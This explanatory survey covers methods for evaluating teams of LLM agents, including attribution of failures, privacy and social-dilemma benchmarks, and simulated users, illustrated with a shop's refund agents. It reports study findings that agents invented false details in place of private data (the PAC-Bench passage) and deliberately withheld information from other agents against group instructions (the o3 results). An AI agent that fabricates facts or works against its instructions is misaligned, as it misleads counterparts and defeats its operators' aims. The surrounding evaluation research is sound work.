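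The formula also penalises large teams. If each milestone has one contributor, a team of N agents that completes every milestone scores 1/N. Zhu, Du and colleagues found that the team score fell as they went from one agent to seven on research tasks, and they linked this to the growing difficulty of collaboration. The formula itself probably accounts for part of the fall.

A model judge also rates the team's communication and planning on five-point scales, and the average is the coordination score. A team can get a high coordination score and still do the task badly. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of five models, at 75 out of 100, and the lowest task score, at 0.21. GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the task. Zhu, Du and colleagues conclude that the models' basic ability is the main reason for success, and that good coordination can't make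 up for a lack of it.

That may be right, but the judge may also have rewarded messages that merely sounded organised. The comparison with human ratings isn't enough to tell, because it covered only the party game Werewolf. Even there, people gave GPT-4o mini an average of 3.61 for communication and the judge gave it 3.00. That gap of 0.61 is larger than the maximum of 0.38 that Zhu, Du and colleagues state.

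### Tracing the actions that led to success

Shu and colleagues object to ratings of coordination from 1 to 5 because they are subjective and can shift when an evaluator updates the judge model, which makes results hard to reproduce. They have the judge answer many narrower yes/no questions instead. The judge first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then works backwards through the run, one round at a time, and decides whether each earlier action helped to make a later contributing action possible. The measure is the share of actions on this list:

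causal collaboration effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions

In one task, a lumberjack agent collects logs, a woodworker makes them into sticks, and a wizard needs the sticks to craft a staff. The judge traced the staff back through these steps and found that 12 of the team's 27 actions, or 44%, had contributed to it. Calculating the same ratio for each agent shows whether one of them did most of the useful work. In the shop's case, the judge would start from the refund and trace it back to the policy decision and the order lookup.

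A person agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 such decisions, for a kappa of 0.64. When Shu and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judge models, the four models under test stayed in the same order, but the gaps between their scores were less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 led GPT-5 Mini by 0.088 with the original judge but by only 0.020 with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. Shu and colleagues report no similar test of a 1-to-5 rating, so their results show that the new measure is fairly stable but don't show whether it is more stable than the old one.

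The measure gives every failed run a score of zero, however far the team got, which makes the averages easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 0.320, which includes zeros for the 48% of its runs that failed. Shu and colleagues conclude from this average that less than a third of all actions contributed to success, but in Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs the share was about 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in its successful runs, at 65%.

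Even the figures for successful runs are an upper bound, because the judge counts any action that was somewhat helpful. All actions count equally, so a "ready" message can count as much as the delivery of the last missing part. A harmful action counts the same as a useless one. If the success check doesn't cover the request for store credit, the measure won't cover it either.

Counting messages doesn't measure how well agents work together. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and solved 36% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11 and solved 52%. Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 faulty messages from the Gemini runs by type of fault. The largest group was 23 messages that were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

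### Missing information and unused information

The payment agent may refund the cancelled card because it never received the request for store credit, or because it received the request but didn't follow it. Better handovers would fix only the first problem.

Liu and colleagues use two scores to tell such failures apart. The success rate S is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. The partial score P gives credit for answers that are partly right or close. If P is much higher than S, the agents probably had most of the information but didn't combine it properly. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88.0% on P and 62.0% on S.

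This evidence is indirect because P measures the agents' answers, not their messages. An agent that never heard from one of the others could also give a nearly correct answer. The message logs allow a more direct test, because a program can check which data an agent received before it answered. Liu and colleagues combined such checks with a review by two people, whose judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.87. Of about 300 runs, 153 succeeded. In 112, an agent answered before it had heard from enough others, in one case after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 90, the agents submitted different answers, and in 86, an agent had all the data but made a calculation error. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

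Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well and mainly fail to combine what they learn. Their counts only partly support this, because the most common fault left agents without enough information. That fault was arguably still a reasoning error, since the agent should have noticed that data was missing. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) likewise found both kinds of failure, along with weak mathematics, but discussion sometimes gave agents a chance to correct errors.

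### Following a constraint from agent to agent

To find out whether information survives a handover, an evaluator can plant something recognisable and search for it later. Mazumder and colleagues give the first agent a unique string, called a tracer, that the others should pass on word for word. They number the agents by their distance from the start and calculate:

tracer durability = deepest layer the tracer reaches / deepest layer in the team

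The shop's triage agent is in layer 0, the policy agent in layer 1 and the payment agent in layer 2. If the tracer appears in the policy agent's output but not in the payment agent's, its durability is 1/2. The shop could run this test by adding an invented store credit code to the request as the tracer. A program can search the outputs for the code, but it counts a correct paraphrase as a loss, and an agent can copy the code without acting on it.

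Code also measures leakage between tasks, which is the share of private identifiers from one task that turn up in the next. Two other measures need a judge:

- Instruction decay is the share of an agent's turns that break a rule after other agents have encouraged it to do so.
- Consensus pollution is the share of responses that treat a planted false statement as true.

Mazumder and colleagues ran the benchmark's 900 tasks in software and data engineering with four small models. The arrangement of the agents explained 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, average durability was at least 96% when agents could reach each other directly, 78% when messages branched out, and 50% when branches merged. Agents in merging teams dropped the tracer 1.6 to 5 times as often per handover as agents in a simple chain. Many of these losses happened when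 an agent combined several messages and left out something found in only one of them. Each task was written for a particular arrangement, so the tasks may account for some of the difference, although Mazumder and colleagues balanced them by subject and complexity.

They also conclude that no model is best on every measure. The open-weight model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B preserved the most tracers (94%). GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rates of leakage and false beliefs, but its lead over Qwen on those two measures was not statistically significant.

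The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the main results, but the reported comparisons with people used GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judges. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with a person on 87% of the labels. It missed 19 rule violations and raised only 4 false alarms, so a similar judge would overstate how often agents follow the rules. Mazumder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether any of the four measures predicts task success.

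### What code can decide

For the shop's three agents, code can answer most questions about who did what, and a judge has to assess what the messages mean.

| Question | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Is the handover note in the right format? | The note and its schema | Code |
| Did the payment agent receive the note before acting? | Message log | Code |
| Which agent issued the refund, and how often? | Tool calls | Code |
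| Does the customer have 90 dollars in store credit? | Database | Code |
| Was the message relevant to the agent that received it? | The message and that agent's task | Judge |
| Did the policy agent faithfully relay the request? | The request and the note | Judge |

A developer can change how the agents communicate so that code answers some of the questions the judge would otherwise answer. If every handover note must have a field for the form of refund, a program can compare that field in the triage agent's and policy agent's notes. The program would catch the lost request for store credit without interpreting a sentence.

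Rule-based grading works less well when a team of agents produces free text. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) graded the same mathematics answers from several multi-agent methods in five ways. One method, AgentVerse, scored 79.0% with a model-based grader and 25.6% with a rule. Another ranked first with the model-based grader and tenth with a different rule. When the researchers checked samples by hand, two model-based graders agreed with people more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best rule. A developer who uses such a rule to compare two team designs might choose the one whose answer format better suits the rule.

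### A rule filter followed by a judge

*PAC-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents that work for different owners and have to complete a shared task, such as agreeing on a schedule, without revealing certain private information. A rule first searches each message for keywords from the agent's private records. A model judge then rates compliance on a three-level rubric that allows partial credit.

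Suppose the shop's agent negotiates with the manufacturer's agent over faulty headphones and must not reveal that customers return 8% of them. The rule can match "8%" in a message, and the judge can decide whether it refers to returns or to something harmless, such as a tax rate. But the rule would miss "about one in twelve", so the judge should also read messages the rule didn't flag.

A run is a joint success only if the agents meet every task requirement and every privacy constraint. In 100 scenarios, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents completed the task 76% of the time and protected the private information 73% of the time, but they did both only 56% of the time. Anyone who looked at only one of the first two figures would greatly overestimate how reliable the agents are.

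About three quarters of the zero scores for privacy came from an agent's first three interactions, so those interactions deserve the closest attention. In a sample of failed tasks, 41% of the failures happened because an agent that couldn't reveal the real details made up false ones. A judge that looks only for leaks would pass those messages. Park and colleagues also warn that their judge may misread constraints written in ordinary language. They checked some of its ratings themselves, so the check wasn't independent.

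### When there is no joint task

The two agents in PAC-Bench still share a goal, but if the shop's agent and a customer's own agent bargain over a disputed refund, each may succeed by making the other worse off. They have no joint task to pass, so an evaluator can instead measure what each side receives, the combined total, and how evenly they split it.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use social dilemmas, which are games where each agent's interests conflict with the group's. In one of them, the public goods game, each of n agents either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the agents. If c agents contribute, an agent's payoff for the round is:

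payoff = 2c/n, plus 1 if the agent kept its unit

With four agents, each receives 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If three contribute, they receive 1.5 each and the fourth receives 2.5, so every agent is tempted to let the others pay. Willis and colleagues measure the total on a scale from the worst possible result to the best:

welfare = (total − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The group with one free rider receives a total of 7, where the minimum possible is 4 and the maximum is 8, so its welfare is 75%. The welfare score doesn't show that one agent received much more than the others. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and approaches 1 when one agent receives everything, would be about 0.11 here. A fair evaluation needs both measures, because the Gini coefficient is 0 even when everyone receives only 1.

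Willis and colleagues asked three small models to write strategies for selfish and for public-spirited users, then turn each strategy into a program. The programs could play without further calls to the models, which made it practical to test hundreds of agents. In a simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. Welfare across three games ended at 57% to 91% in groups of four, but only 4% to 23% in groups of 64, where selfish strategies took over.

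Group size matters in the public goods game because, for each unit it contributes, an agent gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a warning about large groups rather than a forecast, because the agents couldn't communicate or build reputations and the simulated users cared only about earnings. They also suggest that developers test different mixtures of selfish and public-spirited strategies before release. In the public goods game, groups of mostly selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies reached nearly the lowest possible welfare, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite strategies did fairly well even when all of them were selfish.

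Agents can also fail to help each other when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that each required several pieces. Sharing a piece carried no penalty, and the agent kept its own copy. All the agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, but each agent's own payoff depended only on the tasks it submitted. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting. OpenAI's o3 managed 17% of that number, the smaller o3-mini 50%, and the best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79%.

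Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. o3 reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. The agents' recorded reasoning also included explicit decisions to withhold information.

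The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It reached only 17% with automated requests, compared with 50% without them, even though it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs. The program requested every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests as well as with the decision to share. The test still helped to find remedies. A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task.

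The shop can automate one side of a handover in the same way, by replacing the policy agent with a script that makes the correct decision and passes on every request in full. If the payment agent still refunds the cancelled card, better notes from the policy agent won't be enough to fix the problem.

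## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

Suppose the shop's three refund agents fail on 50 requests in a week. Testing each agent with a script in place of another agent takes time, so an engineer can first classify the failures to decide where to look. If an agent withheld information in 30 of the 50 runs, the engineer can start by checking the handover notes.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for this purpose. Six experts read 150 transcripts and sorted the problems they found into 14 types. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts over three rounds, refining the definitions, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

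| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
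| Checking the work | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

One mistake can fit several types. When the customer asked for store credit and got a refund to a cancelled card, the policy agent ignored part of the triage agent's message and withheld that part from the payment agent. The payment agent also didn't ask what form the refund should take. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) handles such overlaps by having a model judge record every type that occurs in a failed run and choose one as the main type.

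Cemri, Pan and colleagues also had a language model assign the labels. With examples in its prompt, the model matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.58 without examples. The accuracy looks high partly because most failure types are absent from most runs. The model found only 77% of the failures that people had labelled.

A MAST label doesn't identify which agent or step to repair, or what caused the failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that failures that look similar can have different root causes. The policy agent may have left out the store credit because it misread the request or because its note had no field for the form of refund. A better prompt might fix the misreading, but a missing field would require a change to the note.

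The labelled behaviour may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect checks appeared in 94% of the failed runs and 50% of the successful ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues used their own list of errors and found at least one in 91.2% of 500 debates in which the agents reached the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The shop should therefore label some successful refunds too, to learn which types of error are more common in failures.

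MAST also fits some systems better than others, because it is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private record, like the shop's agent and a manufacturer's. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but one may never discover what another can do, and MAST has no failure type for that.

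### Defining the decisive step

Failure attribution is the narrower task of naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define that step with a thought experiment. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then:

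decisive step = the earliest t for which Z(run corrected at t) = 0

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. The definition includes the word "earliest" because any of several corrections might have saved the run. In the store credit case, the policy agent could have passed the request along, or the payment agent could have asked about it. The policy agent acted first, so its note is the decisive step. *ASCon* (2026) instead allows several faulty agents per run, each with its own steps and types of failure. *DCFA* (2026) defends the single decisive error as the most useful place to make a repair.

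Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule in TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the team can still recover until that agent misses it, so the miss is the decisive step. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

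The table applies both rules to the store credit case, assuming that whichever agent should have made a check didn't make it.

| The shop's instructions | Earliest correction | Missed check |
|---|---|---|
| No agent has to check the policy agent's note | Policy agent | Policy agent |
| The payment agent must compare the note with the customer's request | Policy agent | Payment agent |
| The triage agent must confirm the form of refund with the customer before payment | Policy agent | Triage agent |

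The missed-check rule works only if the shop has written down who checks what. Chen and colleagues' formula is looser than their explanation because it treats failure as inevitable only when every possible continuation fails. Even without a duty to check, the payment agent might happen to ask the customer about the refund, so the formula, read literally, would make the payment the decisive step in the table's first row too.

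The same ambiguity arises in real transcripts. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed to meet a requirement about a five-minute walk. It is unclear whether the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, failed to pass the requirement on properly or the web agent overlooked it two steps later.

Benchmarks usually report step accuracy, the share of failed runs for which a procedure names the labelled step, and agent accuracy, the share for which it names the labelled agent. Agent accuracy is the coarser measure because an agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. If the labelled step is the policy agent's note, a judge that blames that agent's date check names the right agent but the wrong step.

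### Searching the transcript

The simplest procedure is to give a model judge the whole transcript and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. The judge can compare everything the agents did, but it may miss a single mistake in a long transcript.

A program can instead reveal the transcript one step at a time and ask the judge after each step whether a mistake has occurred. The search ends at the first yes, so a single false alarm produces a wrong answer. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will accept 20 correct steps in a row only 36% of the time.

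In a binary search, the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats the process until one step remains. A run of 32 steps takes five decisions. A judge that makes each decision correctly 90% of the time would find the right step in 59% of these runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that searches the record. It can list the outputs of all the steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. Their fifth procedure takes up to three suspected steps from this agent and re-runs the system from each one. At the suspected step, a program changes the input to steer the system away from the error, and the judge checks whether the next three steps go as expected. The re-run stops after those three steps, so it shows whether the correction helps at first but not whether the whole run would have succeeded.

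The table shows the results, in percent, on TraceElephant with GPT-4o as the judge. The runs come from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents.

| Procedure | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Step accuracy without the task's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
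| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Agent that searches the record | 65.9 | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| Re-running from suspected steps | 66.7 | 33.3 | 27.6 |

The last column is closest to the shop's situation with live customers, because nobody has written down the correct result in advance. Reading everything at once did almost as well as the searching agent. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' tests on a different set of runs, it also used fewer tokens than the step-by-step procedure, about 17,000 per run compared with 88,000.

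In those tests, the step-by-step procedure did better at identifying the step, but not the agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own transcripts were longer, so the later prompts in a step-by-step search contained more text than the judge could use well.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. Chen and colleagues studied runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialists. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. A failed web search shows up immediately, but a bad plan may cause no visible problems until much later.

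### Recording inputs and re-running

Many transcripts contain only what each agent produced. If the payment agent's record reads "refunded 90 dollars to card", an engineer can't tell whether the agent received the request for store credit. Chen and colleagues estimate that output-only records contain too little information to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the runs Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected.

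To measure how much full records help a judge, they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the searching agent. Its accuracy at identifying the agent that caused the failure fell from 66% to 54%, and its accuracy at identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. Their headline figure of a 76% improvement from full records is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. The shop can get this benefit by saving the exact input to every model call, including the instructions and earlier messages the agent saw.

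Re-running added much less. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about six more correct answers among the 220 runs, too few to be confident that the extra work is worthwhile.

Another difficulty is that a re-run can turn out differently by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. Re-running a failed attempt can also succeed by luck. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. A re-run gave the accepted answer of 30%, but the agents had no weather observations for those dates and had guessed from general patterns.

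Luan and colleagues reduce this randomness by replaying the recorded model and tool responses up to the suspected step, then running the system live. This reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the task. The gain was larger when the replay covered more of the run. In 71% of cases it covered only two or three recorded events, so a lot could still vary randomly.

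They then tested whether finding a suspicious step helps to repair a run. They used fixed rules and a model judge to detect signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating an action that couldn't work, and gave the system specific advice at that point. A single intervention per run repaired 20.1% of 536 failed runs, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 6.9% for up to three complete restarts. The experiment didn't test the choice of step and the specific advice separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

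The shop could test its suspicion about the policy agent by replaying the run as far as the handover, then continuing ten times with the original note and ten times with a corrected one. It would compare how often the customer gets store credit with each note. Repeating the runs matters because a single success with the corrected note could be due to chance.

### Whether models are bad at attribution

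Zhang, Yin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models were far from ready to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would give about 21% and 12%, so the models were better than chance at finding the agent but barely better at finding the step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 didn't reliably do better than GPT-4o.

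Newer methods have since raised these scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues turn the transcript into a graph of subtasks and the information that passes between them, then trace the error back through it. Their step accuracy was 29.3% on runs of Magentic-One and 52.0% on runs of automatically assembled teams. Their method looks up human-written solutions from the two benchmarks that supplied Who&When's tasks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) was also better than the model judges at finding the step. Its method generates no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest judge.

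*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a failure often has no single correct explanation. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per run would count one of these reasonable views as an error.

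For MP-Bench, three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs, with no rule for choosing among the steps. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%.

In and colleagues therefore score a judge on how it ranks the suspects. They run the judge three times, order the steps by how often it marked them, and compare that order with the experts' marks. In one version, the score is:

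nDCG = [Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / (the same sum for the best possible order)

Here gᵢ is the share of experts who marked the step in position i. With only the top five positions counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on runs of Magentic-One and 0.80 on runs of automatically assembled teams, while random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier results were due to flawed benchmarks, not a lack of ability in the models.

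This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the judges, the labels and the measure changed at the same time. The new measure is also lenient. If all three experts mark the policy agent's note and only one marks the payment, a judge that ranks the payment first and the note second still scores 0.80.

The 60% figure also needs careful interpretation, because it appears to count marked steps rather than failed runs, and experts can disagree about many steps while agreeing on the main one. Suppose all three experts mark the policy agent's note, and each also marks a different minor mistake. All three then agree on only one of the four marked steps, and any two of them disagree on half, even though they all consider the note a serious mistake.

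Agreement is much higher in studies that ask experts to choose one step by a stated rule.

| Study | What the experts had to do | Agreement before discussion or review |
|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | Mark every step that contributed to the failure | All three marked 16.2% of the marked steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Find the step where failure became inevitable | α = 0.64 for the step, 0.72 for the agent |
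| Luan and colleagues | Find the earliest step with an error that someone could act on | All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Two people choosing at random from a long transcript would rarely pick the same step. An alpha of 0.64 therefore means that two experts chose the same step roughly two thirds of the time, if the calculation treats all mismatches alike. However, Chen and colleagues also say they divided the runs among the annotators in that first round, so it is unclear how many runs more than one expert labelled.

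Luan and colleagues offer firmer evidence, since three people labelled each of the 536 runs. At least two of them chose the same step in 95.9% of runs. Agreement was probably easier because they had practised on examples first and the errors usually came near the start. They agreed less about what had gone wrong. All three gave the same step, the same set of failure types and the same main type in only 39.2% of runs. A fourth person made the final decision, which in 100 runs did not fully match any of the three original labels.

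One label can therefore hide reasonable disagreements, as In and colleagues argue, especially about the reason for a failure. But experts with a clear rule agree on the step far more often than GPT-4o matched the final labels in TraceElephant, so much of its error probably came from real mistakes rather than reasonable disagreements. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models' scores on MP-Bench don't show how often they would find a single decisive step.

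The shop doesn't need to narrow the failure to a single step anyway, since an engineer can read three suspicious steps almost as easily as one. In and colleagues found that combinations of three models ranked the steps better than any of those models alone, even when the single model ran three times. The shop could run three different models and have the engineer start with the steps that more than one of them flags.

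Counts over many runs may be more dependable than verdicts on single runs. In Who&When's runs of Magentic-One, all three of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' procedures made many mistakes on single runs but correctly identified the agent that was most often responsible. If the judges attribute most of the 50 failed refunds to the policy agent, the engineer has good reason to start with that agent, but should still read a few transcripts before changing it.

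## Producing test conversations with simulated users

The 50 failed refunds came from real customers. Before releasing a new version of its assistant, the shop has no conversations with that version to grade, so it has to produce some. To test single replies, it can use a fixed list of inputs. But it can't write the customer's side of a whole conversation in advance, because each message depends on what the assistant has just written. If the assistant asks for an order number, the customer supplies it. If the assistant refuses the refund, the customer may argue, ask for a manager or leave.

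### Replay, role-play and simulation

Recorded customer messages are the easiest to obtain. Suppose the old assistant asked the headphones customer whether to refund the original card, and the customer answered, "Yes." It then asked whether the customer still had the box, and the customer answered, "No, I threw it away." The new version asks the same questions in the opposite order. If the shop replays the recording, the customer now claims to have the box and seems to turn down a refund to the card. The assistant may reasonably hold back the refund, and the run fails although the new version did nothing wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) gives this as the reason Meta doesn't rely on exact replay to test its business agents.

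People can play the customer and adapt to whatever the assistant writes, but they are slow and expensive, and two people may play the same customer differently. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks. At that pace, testing each new version on 200 refund conversations would take about 30 hours of participants' time.

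A simulated user is a language model told to play the customer. It can adapt like a person and run hundreds of conversations overnight, but an evaluator can't assume it behaves like a real customer.

### Writing the customer's part

The developer has to decide what the simulated customer wants, knows and sees, how it behaves, and when it leaves. For the headphones customer with the cancelled card, the brief might look like this:

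| Part of the brief | Headphones refund |
|---|---|
| Goal | Return the headphones and get 90 dollars in store credit |
| Known facts | Email address, order number, date of purchase, cancelled card |
| Persona | Writes short messages and is slightly impatient |
| What it sees | The assistant's messages, but not its instructions, tool calls or reasoning |
| When it stops | The assistant has confirmed the store credit or clearly refused it |

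Luo and Gao build such briefs from past conversations. Their system first extracts the original user's requests, which they call intents, and the answers that user gave to the agent's questions. During the test, the simulator presents the requests one at a time, keeping the original wording where it still makes sense and otherwise changing as little as possible. It must express every original intent and add none, which matters more than matching tone or wording. If it left out a request for store credit, an assistant that can't issue store credit would seem to have improved. If it added a request for free shipping, a good assistant might seem to have got worse.

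The simulator also mustn't invent facts to keep the conversation going. It answers a question only if the answer is in its brief, and otherwise says it doesn't know. Where Meta has removed private details from the original conversation, the brief supplies made-up values that work in the test, such as a valid order number. The prompt in *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has similar rules and adds that the simulator should reveal withheld details only when the assistant asks for them directly.

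A developer can also write a brief from scratch to simulate customers who are rare in the records. Luo and Gao use this method for spam, attempted break-ins, unusual spelling and anxious users.

In long conversations, a simulator may lose track of its own requests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, therefore keep the list of requests outside the conversation as a stack, with the current request on top. Before each message, the model can add an item, remove a finished one, change one or leave the stack alone. Only then does it write to the agent. With Qwen3 235B as the simulator, this raised a score for following the brief from 73.1 to 91.3 on τ³-Bench's retail tasks and from 75.1 to 87.0 on its airline tasks. (The same model also played the agent and judged the simulator, so the scores may be too generous.)

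The agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on the retail tasks but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on the airline tasks. A more obedient simulator can plausibly raise the rate, because it is less likely to forget a request and make the agent fail, or lower it, because it is less likely to reveal too much and make the agent's work easier.

The rule for ending the conversation also needs care. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks that the caller doesn't hang up in the same turn as it gives essential information, because the agent would then have no chance to act on it. Clearer instructions can prevent some of these faults. After *BizAgentBench* (2026) revised a prompt to specify the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control back to the agent, protocol violations fell from 4 of 50 tasks to none.

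### Testing the simulator first

Luo and Gao test the simulator separately from the agent, using four criteria:

- Intent consistency: the simulator expresses all the required intents and creates no others.
- Persona consistency: its questions, answers, tone and emotion fit the original user or the written persona.
- Comprehensibility: its messages make sense and don't reveal its instructions or reasoning.
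- Measurement stability: repeated runs with an unchanged agent preserve the task and give about the same results.

The last test matters because an unstable simulator adds to the agent's own variation between runs and makes small improvements harder to detect. Luo and Gao also ask people whether they prefer the simulated conversation or the replayed one, but they don't treat this preference as proof that the simulator is valid, since a conversation can sound natural and still leave out a request. They publish no scores for their simulator on the four tests and don't claim it is equivalent to real users.

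A simulator that passes these tests will still make mistakes in some runs. *EVA-Bench* has a model judge read every conversation for errors by the simulated caller that could spoil the result, such as missing information or repeated requests for something the agent has already done. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work on a command line, blames the simulator if it left early or went off script while the agent was still responding, but not if the agent crashed before the simulator could raise a request. The shop should check successful runs for simulator errors as well as failed ones. If it discards only the failures that the simulator caused, and keeps the successes in which the simulator gave too much away, the assistant's score will be too high.

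### People in the simulator's place

None of these checks shows whether the assistant would do equally well with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people in the United States. Each participant read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

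The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, by the benchmark's usual database check. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. One task shows how this can happen. A person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, had trouble with the identity check, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full, polite sentences and finished in three.

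To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues created the User-Sim Index. It covers four kinds of behaviour: style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature, such as the share of very short messages, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives about 48. The similarities are averaged within each kind of behaviour, and the index combines the four averages with two other scores:

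index = [four behaviour scores + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + survey agreement] / 6

The calibration error measures how much the agent's success with the simulator differs from its success with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference at each level, and average these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Survey agreement measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

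The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The largest gap was in style, where DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

A high index doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate, which counts for only one sixth of the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people, but its index was only 61.9. GPT-5.1 had twice the calibration error but a higher index of 73.5. A shop that wants to predict its success rate should look at the calibration error first.

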